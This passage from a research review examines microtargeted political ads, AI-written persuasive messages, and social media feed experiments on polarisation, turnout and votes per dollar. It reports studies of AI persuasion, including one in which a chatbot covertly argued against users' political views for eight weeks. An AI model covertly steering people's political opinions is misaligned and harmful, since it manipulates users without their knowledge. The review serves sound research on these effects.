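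The subject of the ads probably matters too. By 2016 most Americans had firm opinions of Clinton and Trump, but probably fewer had firm opinions about the US Citizenship Act.

Campaigns can benefit from differences between ads without tailoring them to voters, by testing several and showing everyone the best one. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments that campaigns had run on 617 of their ads, with more than 500,000 respondents, and found "small but meaningful variation" in how well the ads worked. (Several of the researchers worked for Swayable, a company that tests ads.) Campaign staff are poor at guessing which ads will work, according to Stafford in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, because they tend to be younger and more political than swing voters and assume that what works on them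 will work on others.

### Matching ads to personality

Party and age are crude traits, and after 2016 Cambridge Analytica made people fear ads fitted to a voter's personality. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) ran the best-known field test of that idea in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*. Their three Facebook campaigns advertised cosmetics and games and reached over 3.7 million people.

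Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted them by what they had "liked", using a database that linked millions of users' likes to their scores on a personality questionnaire. People who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate*, for example, tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers wrote ads for each type and, in the first two campaigns, showed both kinds of ad to both kinds of audience.

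| Product | Trait | People reached | Sales or installs per 100,000 reached, matched ad | Same, mismatched or standard ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | Extraversion | 3,129,993 | 15 | 10 |
| Crossword app | Openness to experience | 84,176 | 661 | 507 |
| Puzzle game | Introversion | 534,250 | 374 | 324 |

The first row is the source of the often-repeated claim that matching raises purchases by up to 50 per cent. That increase amounts to about five extra sales per 100,000 women reached, and matching made no difference to clicks. In the crossword campaign, the whole gain came from people low in openness, who prefer the familiar. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the ad written for them, but the difference was not statistically significant. The puzzle campaign compared one tailored ad with the company's usual one in a single introverted audience,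 so it is harder to tell whether the tailored ad did better because it matched the audience or because it was a better ad. Matz and colleagues report additional evidence that the ad's general appeal did not fully explain the result.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not establish what caused the extra sales. The study's researchers chose the audiences, but Facebook chose who in each audience saw which ad. For example, Facebook might have shown the introvert ad to introverts who often buy cosmetics, and the extravert ad to introverts who seldom do. The matched ad would then have sold more even if its wording made no difference. This problem is called divergent delivery, and *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (American Marketing Association, 2025) reports that researchers have since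 demonstrated it in a real comparison of ads.

In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues agreed that such algorithms can threaten field studies, but thought it highly unlikely that the algorithms explained these results. The original paper gives this some support, because the effect on sales remained after adjusting for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. But Facebook's predictions use much more than age and gender. Facebook also did not divide the crossword audiences evenly. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matched ad and only 8,926 saw the mismatched one. This could be due to different budgets or to the matched ad being easier for Facebook's system to place. The campaigns are good evidence that personality-matched ads can sell more when Facebook delivers them, but weaker evidence that the matching caused the extra sales.

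A survey avoids the delivery problem because the researcher decides who sees each ad. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) showed ten real political ads from Facebook to 440 people in the UK, and then to 804. A language model had scored how strongly each ad should appeal to people open to new experiences. Participants found an ad less persuasive the further its score was from their own openness score, by 0.07 to 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each standard deviation of mismatch.

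The researchers acknowledge that these effects are tiny but argue that they add up. They calculate that matching would "persuade" an extra 2,490 of every 100,000 people. That word is too strong, because the calculation counts people whose rating of an ad passes the middle of the scale, and someone can call an ad persuasive without changing their mind. Simchon and colleagues defend their measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but that means the ratings account for only about a sixth of the variation in those outcomes. The literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) gives another reason for caution, describing experiments in which changing a chatbot's emotional language and personality affected how much people trusted it but didn't consistently affect what they gave to charity.

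Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, showed some participants a pop-up warning that an ad might be tailored to their personality. People again rated ads that matched their personality as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference.

### Messages written by language models

Until recently, a campaign that wanted many versions of an ad had to pay someone to write them, but language models can now do this. Simchon and colleagues used GPT-3 and ChatGPT to rewrite political ads for people high or low in openness. Matching the ad to the person's openness had an effect of 0.01 points with GPT-3, which was not quite significant, and 0.03 points with ChatGPT. Both effects were smaller than the one they had found with the original ads.

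*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) is a more direct test, because it measured attitudes and included a strong untailored message. The researchers asked 8,587 Americans for up to nine facts about themselves, such as age, education and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person a message of about 200 words on one of four issues. Some people got a message tailored to their real traits, some got one tailored to false traits, and some got the most persuasive message GPT-4 could write for a general audience. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved support, compared with a control group.

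| Issue | Tailored correctly | Tailored to false traits | Untailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| All four | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

Tailored messages were no more persuasive overall than the general message, and on China and NATO they did significantly worse. The overall difference of −1.4 points is not significant (p = 0.226), and the p-value implies a confidence interval from about −3.6 to +0.9. This rules out an average gain of much more than 14 per cent over the general message, whereas Tappin and colleagues found 70 per cent. Giving GPT-4 more facts about a person did not make its messages more persuasive either.

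The two experiments tailored messages in different ways. Tappin and colleagues chose among finished ads using data on how thousands of people had responded to them. Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages for particular kinds of reader, such as a religious Democrat in her fifties, without such data. They suggest that GPT-4 may predict poorly what appeals to these readers, or write for a stereotype that puts real people off. The best argument about NATO may also have little to do with the reader's age or religion, in which case better predictions would not help.

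Campaigns in late 2026 can use far better models than GPT-4, whose tailored messages failed to persuade more in 2024, but later tests mostly haven't found an advantage for tailoring either. In two survey experiments, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that AI-written messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, but found no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic one. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports a similar result for highly personalised messages about climate policy, where tailoring should have had a good chance of working because different groups want different things.

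The most informative of the newer studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), randomly assigned people to a written message or a conversation with an AI model, which either had their personal data or did not. Personalisation added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27 per cent more persuasive. These results suggest that a campaign with a limited budget would do better to improve its general message than to personalise it.

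Some results are more favourable to tailoring. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), in its review of earlier work, reports that GPT-4 with demographic data about its opponent was more persuasive than a human debater in roughly two-thirds of trials. But this doesn't show how much the personal data contributed, and a debate, unlike an ad, gives a model several chances to adjust its argument. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), which tested appeals for donations, personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of two studies, and appeals personalised to the wrong traits did worse in both. GPT-4's falsely tailored political messages had also done only half as well as its general one. Getting a voter wrong may therefore hurt a campaign more than getting them right helps it, which matters because campaigns work from lists and inferences that are often mistaken.

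The evidence is still limited. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation.

### Votes, attitudes and polarisation

None of these experiments measured votes. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck asked whom people intended to vote for, and Argyle and colleagues asked about support for candidates with particular views. Matz and colleagues counted purchases and app installs. Simchon and colleagues collected ratings of the ads, as did Carrella and colleagues. The other political experiments measured people's attitudes to a policy in the same survey, usually minutes after they saw the message.

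Haenschen's Texas experiment comes closest to testing whether tailored messages affect actual turnout, but she assigned its four issues at random instead of matching them to voters.

Attitudes measured straight after a message may be a poor guide to its effect in a feed, where people scroll past it and then see something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The study tested a chatbot rather than ads, but the gap suggests that persuasion can depend heavily on whether people are paying attention to an argument.

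Only Argyle and colleagues measured anything close to affective polarisation. Their messages, which argued against each participant's position, made some people's views more moderate but had weaker and less consistent effects on how participants regarded their political opponents.

Tailored ads don't have to increase issue polarisation more than a single ad would, either. In the minimum-wage example, suppose 70 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans initially support the policy, a gap of 40 points. Showing everyone the fairness ad widens the gap to 44 points, because it mostly moves Democrats. Tailoring widens it only to 42, because Republicans see an ad that works on them. The outcome would be different if each party sent its own supporters whatever made them angriest at the other side, but none of these experiments tested that.

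## What happens to polarisation when the partisan mix of a feed changes

No published experiment appears to have replaced some of the ads people see from their own party with ads from an opposing party. Researchers have run similar experiments with ordinary posts, changing how much of a feed comes from like-minded sources or how much hostility towards political opponents it contains.

People see far more posts than political ads, so if a large change in posts does not affect polarisation, a smaller change in ads probably won't affect it much either. The comparison is limited because posts come largely from friends and accounts the user chose to follow, while ads come from whoever paid for them. Campaigns also write ads to win votes or money, whereas most posts have nothing to do with politics.

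### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test, which was part of the same partnership with Meta. The test covered 23,377 American Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

Facebook's software gave every user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. The researchers counted a source as liberal if it scored 0.4 or below, conservative if it scored 0.6 or above, and neither if it fell in between. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, they then moved everything from sources on the participant's own side lower in the feed. This included non-political posts, such as a like-minded cousin's holiday photos, because the scores were for sources rather than individual posts.

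The table compares the feeds in this experiment with those in two others that Meta and the academics ran over the same three months. The last column leaves out sources that were neither like-minded nor "cross-cutting" (from the other side).

| Facebook feed | Like-minded | Cross-cutting | Like-minded share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (control) | 53.7% | 20.7% | 72% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 56% |
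| Newest posts first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 72% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 72% |

Only the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed the partisan balance of users' feeds. It reduced the share of content from like-minded sources, but content from the other side replaced less than half of what was lost. The rest was replaced by content from sources with no clear leaning.

The treatment cut like-minded posts from 143 a day to 92, or by about 360 a week. The average Facebook user in the ad-removal study by Allcott and colleagues saw 23 political ads a week. But only about 7 per cent of what the median American user saw on Facebook was political. If the same share applied to the removed posts, the treatment removed roughly 25 political posts a week, about as many as the political ads. The cut was much larger than the number of ads only if non-political posts are counted. Nyhan and colleagues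 deliberately included those posts because they can still remind people which side they are on.

Nyhan and colleagues found that seeing less like-minded content had no measurable effect on affective polarisation or on seven other political attitudes. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. The eighth was for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. This consistency rose by 0.056 standard deviations, the opposite of what the echo-chamber theory predicts, but the increase was not significant after adjustment for the number of tests. None of 272 subgroup estimates was significant either.

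The experiment could detect smaller effects among its participants than among Facebook users as a whole. Among participants, the researchers could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.019 standard deviations. Weighting the participants to represent all Facebook users made the estimates less precise, and for those seven outcomes the researchers rule out only effects larger than 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size would equal nearly five years of the long-run rise in American affective polarisation, at the rate of 0.021 standard deviations a year used in the ad study.

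For ethical reasons, the researchers reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it. They warn that increasing it might polarise people even if reducing it does not make them less polarised.

### Newest posts first

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced Facebook's and Instagram's usual ranking with one that put the newest posts first. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook. After three months, the change had not significantly altered affective or issue polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

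This result is weak evidence about echo chambers, although people often cite it for that purpose. As the table shows, the chronological feed reduced like-minded and cross-cutting content by about the same proportion, so the balance between them stayed at 72 per cent. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), the share of content from untrustworthy sources on Facebook rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. Participants also saw more political content and spent much less time on the platforms. Some of these changes might increase polarisation and others reduce it, so a null result for their combined effect does not show that each change was harmless.

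In the third experiment, about 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but Princeton's public affairs school reports that their polarisation did not change (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The partisan balance of their feeds also hardly changed.

### Leaving the platform

Deactivating an account removes both the posts and the ads. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They paid 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The larger payment cut the number of days people used the platform by about 83 per cent over the five weeks when only the first group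 was being paid to stay off.

Leaving Facebook reduced affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram by 0.030. Neither result was significant after adjustment, and the unadjusted confidence interval for Facebook only just excluded zero. Still, the two estimates came from separate samples and were nearly the same, which makes a small real effect more likely than either result would alone. An effect of this size would equal about 18 months of the long-run rise in affective polarisation. For issue polarisation, the results rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations in either direction.

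An earlier experiment, before the 2018 midterm elections, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because people hear so much about politics elsewhere during a presidential election that leaving one platform matters less, or because the two surveys asked about different issues.

Deactivation had no significant effect on turnout, and the intervals exclude changes of more than about 1.6 percentage points either way. It clearly reduced political participation, mainly in online activities such as signing petitions and posting about politics, which are harder to do without an account.

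The result for vote choice is less settled. Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's reported margin over Biden by 2.6 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 4.6), but after adjustment the result narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold (0.076, against a cutoff of 0.05). The researchers also suggest the estimate may be too large, because deactivation barely changed how favourably people viewed Trump, and a change that small would normally go with a fall of only about 0.8 points in his margin.

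Removing list-targeted ads had appeared to do the opposite, raising Trump's margin by 2.7 points. Both effects could be real if the ads favoured Biden while the rest of Facebook favoured Trump, but chance is at least as good an explanation.

### The dispute over emergency ranking changes

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group in the chronological-feed experiment did not see the usual Facebook feed throughout the study. Around the election, partway through the study, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

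Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on news links to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If untrustworthy sources supplied 100 of every 1,000 posts in the chronological feed, they would have supplied about 59 in the algorithmic one. Without a 24 per cent drop, the 59 would have been about 78, and the gap between the feeds would have been about half as large. This calculation overstates the correction because the drop covered only part of the experiment. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently.

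Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures*, reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had already warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results, but Bagchi and colleagues did not think this caveat was enough, given that the system changed during the experiment.

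The criticism concerns exposure to misinformation and bears on polarisation only indirectly. Jackson, who worked on the congressional investigation into the attack on the US Capitol, describes 12 of the 63 measures in a leaked memo he helped to write. Some of them demoted posts that Facebook's software classified as likely hate speech or incitement. If the algorithmic feed was less hostile than normal, comparing it with a chronological feed may have understated the algorithm's usual effect on polarisation. Nobody can calculate by how much, because Meta has not published the full list of measures or their dates.

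This problem is smaller for the like-minded experiment because both of its groups kept Facebook's ranking, so the emergency changes should have affected both. But its results still come from a period when Facebook was temporarily suppressing some of its most inflammatory content.

### Less and more hostility on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied feeds by the content of posts rather than their source, and they did find an effect on polarisation. They did not need X's cooperation because their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered the feed as it loaded.

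A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence, and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Hostile posts made up 10.6 per cent of what participants saw in the first three days, when the researchers changed nothing.

For the next seven days, the researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, they inserted extra hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. The day after the experiments ended, they asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters.

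People who had seen less hostility felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate the size of each change with about three years' increase in American partisan animosity.

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because they come from separate groups and the effects are in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. In short surveys inside the feed, the changes were at least as large. About three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, so few can have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

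A 23 per cent increase had as much effect as a 91 per cent cut, which is odd. Adding hostility may do more harm than removing it does good, or one of the estimates may be off by chance. Nyhan and colleagues suspected a similar asymmetry for like-minded content. It is also unclear how long the change lasts. While scrolling, participants reported more anger and sadness when hostility was added and less when it was removed, but those differences had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured warmth again later.

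### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the platform's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. About three-quarters had used the algorithmic feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effect of switching it on separately from that of switching it off.

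Switching the algorithm on or off did not change a combined score for partisanship and affective polarisation (−0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off). Political opinions changed only when the algorithm was switched on, which moved an index of views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations to the right (0.04 to 0.21). For example, people were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.

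The algorithm showed people somewhat more conservative posts, more from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations. New users of the algorithmic feed also started to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues think this explains why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people still see posts from the accounts they already follow. A 2022 audit of Twitter using automated accounts, *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this explanation. It found that the accounts a user followed affected the partisan slant of the feed more than the algorithm did.

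The explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently, and only about 1,200 of them took part. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly changing. If so, the algorithm may have widened disagreement on issues without making people like the other party any less, though the sample was too small to be sure.

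These results make it harder to interpret experiments that remove something from people's feeds. If early exposure has a lasting effect, the chronological-feed experiment could find no change even though the algorithm had already influenced users. The same applies to the ad-removal experiment.

### Whether the treatments explain the results

The experiments differed greatly in how much hostile content they removed. Piccardi and colleagues' participants saw 158 posts a day on average, about 17 of them hostile, so a 91 per cent cut removed about 15 a day. Demoting like-minded sources on Facebook removed only 1.2 uncivil posts a day. The categories differ, since a post can be rude without being political or attack the other party politely, but that hardly explains a twelvefold difference.

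Sample size does not explain why the Facebook experiment found no effect on polarisation. Over three years, the long-run trend in polarisation amounts to very roughly 0.06 standard deviations, about three times the smallest effect Nyhan and colleagues could have detected among their participants.

The two X experiments also suggest that the treatment matters. On the same platform, removing or adding hostile posts changed how people felt about the other party, while switching the whole algorithm on or off did not. The ordinary algorithm may still have an immediate effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 study of Twitter's ranking, found that users felt worse about their political opponents right after reading posts the algorithm had picked than after reading posts from a chronological timeline. Such reactions may fade, or other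 content may offset them over several weeks.

The chronological-feed experiment fits this explanation less well, because it nearly halved uncivil content on Facebook without reducing polarisation. But uncivil content made up only about 3 per cent of the normal feed, and the chronological feed also showed people more political and untrustworthy content.

Other differences could matter. Piccardi and colleagues screened out people who saw little politics, and about a third of the content in their participants' feeds was political, compared with 7 per cent for the median Facebook user. Their treatment lasted one week instead of three months, and they measured feelings only towards the other party. The difference in treatment is the most likely explanation, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied the source and the hostility of posts separately among the same users.

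If a platform changed everyone's feed, politicians and activists might also write different posts, because different kinds of posts would get attention. None of these studies could measure such effects, and neither could the ad-removal experiment.

### Same-party ads and hostile ads

An ad for campaign merchandise and an ad that calls the other party a danger to the country may reach the same skewed audience. Both ads add same-party content to supporters' feeds, and Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect from reducing such content. The attack ad also adds hostility, which Piccardi and colleagues found can make people colder towards the other side. But the same skew keeps the attack ad away from the people it insults, who might have reacted worse. Figures on which party's supporters received an ad don't distinguish these cases. The ad-removal study doesn't distinguish them either,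 because it sorted ads by purpose rather than tone, and a fundraising ad can be as hostile as an attack ad.

Most users would see little hostile content from political ads even if every ad were hostile. In 2020, the average Facebook user saw about three political ads a day, and the median user just over one. By comparison, Piccardi and colleagues inserted an average of 11 hostile posts a day (the median was about 5), which lowered warmth by 2.5 degrees. The 1 per cent of Facebook users who saw the most political ads saw at least 25 a day, but the ad-removal experiment included fewer than 400 of them, too few to detect an effect of that size.

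## How the studies compare and why the effects are hard to measure

Researchers have tested each step from exposure to attitudes to votes, but mostly in separate studies with different people, ads and outcomes.

| Study | Link tested | What varied | Outcome | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues, US 2019 | Exposure | Candidate in the ad, with identical targeting | Democratic share of recipients | 69% for Sanders, 39% for Trump | One ad per candidate, small budgets, older ad system |
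| Bär and colleagues, EU 2024 | Exposure | Type of party (not randomised) | Men's share of viewers | About 3 points higher for populist parties | No data on interests or lists |
| Allcott and colleagues, US 2020 | Attitudes | Removal of all political ads on Facebook | Affective polarisation | −0.002 standard deviations (standard error 0.017) | Only the last six weeks of the campaign |
| Nyhan and colleagues, US 2020 | Attitudes | Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Affective polarisation | No measurable effect | Posts, not ads |
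| Piccardi and colleagues, X | Attitudes | Fewer or more hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.1 with fewer, −2.5 with more | Posts, not ads, for one week |
| Tappin and colleagues, US 2022 | Attitudes | Tailored ad or best single ad | Support for a policy | Tailoring about 70% more persuasive | Survey, not a feed |
| Kim and colleagues, US 2016 | Votes | Exposure to suppression ads (not randomised) | Turnout | −1.9 points | Facebook chose who saw the ads |
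| Bär and colleagues, Germany 2021 | Votes | Candidates' impressions (not randomised) | Candidates' votes | +2.1% per 200,000 impressions | Stronger candidates may advertise more |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, US 2020 | Votes | One organisation's ads | Turnout | −0.06 points on average, 0.7-point gap between Biden and Trump leaners | No data on vote choice |
| Coppock and colleagues, Florida 2018 | Votes | Ads by ZIP code | Democratic vote share | −0.04 points (standard error 0.85) | Very little exposure |
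| Haenschen, Texas 2018 | Votes | Ads on four issues | Turnout | −0.04 points overall, +1.7 for one issue in competitive districts | Strongest of eight subgroup results |
| Allcott and colleagues, US 2020 | Votes | Removal of all political ads on Facebook | Margin for own party's candidate | +2.0 points from seeing ads (standard error 1.1) | Self-reported votes |

Allcott and colleagues came closest to covering every step from ad exposure to voting, because they recorded which party's ads people received and then measured the same people's attitudes and votes. But they did not vary how one-sided those ads were, and Ali and colleagues did not measure attitudes or votes, so combining the two results does not show how delivery skew affects votes.

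### Votes per thousand dollars

The studies seem comparable when their results are expressed as votes per euro. Bär and colleagues estimate a cost of €4 per vote in Germany, or 250 votes per €1,000, with a confidence interval from about 130 to 360.

For the United States, Allcott and colleagues started from the ads people saw in the control group. Over six weeks, the average partisan saw 55 more presidential ads favouring their own party than favouring the other one. At $25.10 per thousand impressions, those 55 ads cost $1.39. Seeing political ads raised the margin for a person's own party by an estimated 0.020 votes, so

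0.020 votes / $1.39 = 0.014 votes per dollar, or 14 per $1,000.

The confidence interval runs from about −2 to 30 net votes per $1,000, so the researchers reject a return above 30. They compare this with Spenkuch and Toniatti's (2018) study of television ads, which estimated a cost of $170 per vote, or about 6 votes per $1,000. If the small estimates of Acronym's effect on turnout are right, that effect alone yields roughly 0.2 net votes per $1,000.

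The upper limit of 30 votes per $1,000 uses the broad definition of a presidential ad. Under the narrow definition, partisans saw only 22 extra ads for their own side, costing $0.54. The same 0.020 votes then work out to 37 per $1,000, and the upper limit rises to about 76.

The American figures are also net votes, so a person who switches from one candidate to the other counts twice. The German figure counts only the votes a candidate gains. Bär and colleagues assumed these votes came from rival candidates rather than from people who would have stayed at home. If they all came from the main rival, a gain of 250 votes would count as 500 net votes, which would widen the gap with the American result.

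Currency explains little of that gap, since a euro was worth about $1.18 in 2021. Ad prices matter more, because a thousand impressions cost about €10 in Germany and $25 in the United States. Counting votes per thousand impressions removes the difference in ad prices. Allcott and colleagues did this for five earlier experiments: Broockman and Green's on a state legislative race, Turitto and colleagues' on a Texas primary, Hager's on ads for the Christian Democrats in Berlin, Coppock and colleagues' in Florida, and Enríquez and colleagues' on ads about incumbents' records in Mexico. The table adds the German regression and converts standard errors to approximate confidence intervals.

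| Election | Votes per 1,000 impressions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| US state legislature, 2012 | 0.9 | −0.6 to 2.4 |
| Texas primary, 2014 | 0.7 | −1.8 to 3.2 |
| Berlin, 2016 | 0.9 | −0.4 to 2.2 |
| Florida, 2018 | −0.4 | −16 to 15 |
| Mexican municipalities, 2018 | 23 | −5 to 51 |
| US presidential, 2020 (broad definition) | 0.4 | 0.0 to 0.7 |
| US presidential, 2020 (narrow definition) | 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.9 |
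| Germany, 2021 (regression) | 2.5 | 1.3 to 3.6 |

Every experiment's interval includes zero (for the 2020 election under the broad definition, the lower end is −0.04). The German study is the only one in the table whose interval excludes zero, and the only one without random assignment. Confounding would produce this pattern, for example if candidates who bought more ads also knocked on more doors. But the Texas, Florida and Mexican experiments are too imprecise to contradict the German estimate.

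The elections also differed. Nearly every American voter already had an opinion of Trump and Biden, while many Germans probably knew little about their local candidates and so could learn more from an ad.

The ads also differed in purpose. Bär and colleagues used a language model to sort the German candidates' ads and found that 38 per cent were meant to persuade, 31 per cent to mobilise and 0.2 per cent to raise donations. In the American experiment, 46 per cent of presidential ad impressions came from fundraising ads. Dividing votes by the cost of all those ads understates what the persuasive ones achieved and leaves out any votes the campaigns later won with the money they raised.

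However, an ad's purpose may matter less than this suggests. German candidates who got a larger share of their impressions from persuasive or mobilising ads did not do significantly better than others with the same total number of impressions. That is a little surprising if the ads' arguments won the votes, but the ads might have worked simply by making candidates' names familiar.

Finally, the American experiment measured the average effect of all the ads, since Meta removed every one, while the German regression estimates the effect of additional ads. These would differ if the first few ads a person sees have more effect than later ones. Bär and colleagues tested for such diminishing returns and found only weak signs of them.

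### Effects too small to detect

The number of people an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to find. For a yes-or-no outcome such as turnout, the usual formula is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the share who vote and d is the effect. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect if it exists.

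If half of people vote, detecting an effect of 1.5 percentage points takes

2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.015² ≈ 17,400 people per group.

Detecting 0.3 points takes about 436,000. The effect is a fifth as large, so the sample has to be 25 times larger.

Allcott and colleagues designed their Facebook experiment to detect a 1.5-point change in reported turnout, with fewer than 9,000 people in each treatment group. They needed fewer than 17,400 per treatment group because people who answer political surveys vote at high rates. At 80 per cent turnout, the formula gives about 11,200, and a larger control group and adjustment for past voting reduce the number further.

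By the same formula, an experiment can reliably detect effects of roughly 2.8 times its standard error or larger, which is about 0.3 points for Acronym's average effect on turnout. Differences in the effect between groups of voters are harder to detect. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves and compare the effects, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a difference takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

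Acronym's estimate of a 0.7-point gap between Biden leaners and Trump leaners had a standard error of about 0.33 points. Even if the true gap was exactly 0.7 points, the experiment had only a slightly better than even chance of producing a statistically significant result. If the true gap was half that, the estimate would have had to be nearly twice the true gap to be significant. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to exaggerate it, so the strongest result from Texas may also be too large.

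Commercial advertisers have the same problem, even though they can count sales. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large field experiments with American retailers and brokerages, most of which reached millions of customers. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide, so an advertiser might be unable to tell a campaign that lost half its money from one that made a 50 per cent profit.

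This is because purchases vary enormously compared with the cost of an ad. Lewis and Rao report that the standard deviation of sales per customer is often ten times the mean. Suppose customers spend $10 on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and the ads cost 20 cents per person. Detecting a 20-cent rise in sales, just enough to match that cost, would take about 3.9 million people per group. Lewis and Rao (2013) wrote in an earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, that a "small" impact on such a noisy outcome "can generate positive returns".

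The effect on political donations is similarly uncertain. Allcott and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on presidential advertising raised 69 cents in donations, but the confidence interval runs from a decrease of 83 cents to an increase of $2.21, so the ads may have raised nothing or more than twice what they cost.

The experiment could reliably detect an effect of about 3 points on the vote margin. The ads cost $1.39 per person, so to have an effect that large, they would have had to win each net vote for about $45 or less. If they had won votes at the television price of $170, the effect would have been 0.8 points, which is smaller than the standard error. Ads with that effect would still be as good a use of a campaign's money as television.

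A very small effect can also decide an election. Suppose a party has 2.5 million registered supporters in a state, and its ads raise their turnout by 0.3 points. That is 7,500 extra votes, enough to turn a 5,000-vote loss into a win. But an experiment would need 872,000 of those supporters, split between two groups, to have a good chance of detecting the increase. Most elections aren't that close, so an effect this small would rarely change the winner.

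### How delivery spoils comparisons between ads

Even a very large sample does not help if the groups being compared are different. This happens when researchers use a platform's own tools to test one ad against another, in what advertisers call an A/B test. The problem is divergent delivery, which critics raised against the field test of personality-matched ads. It arises in three steps:

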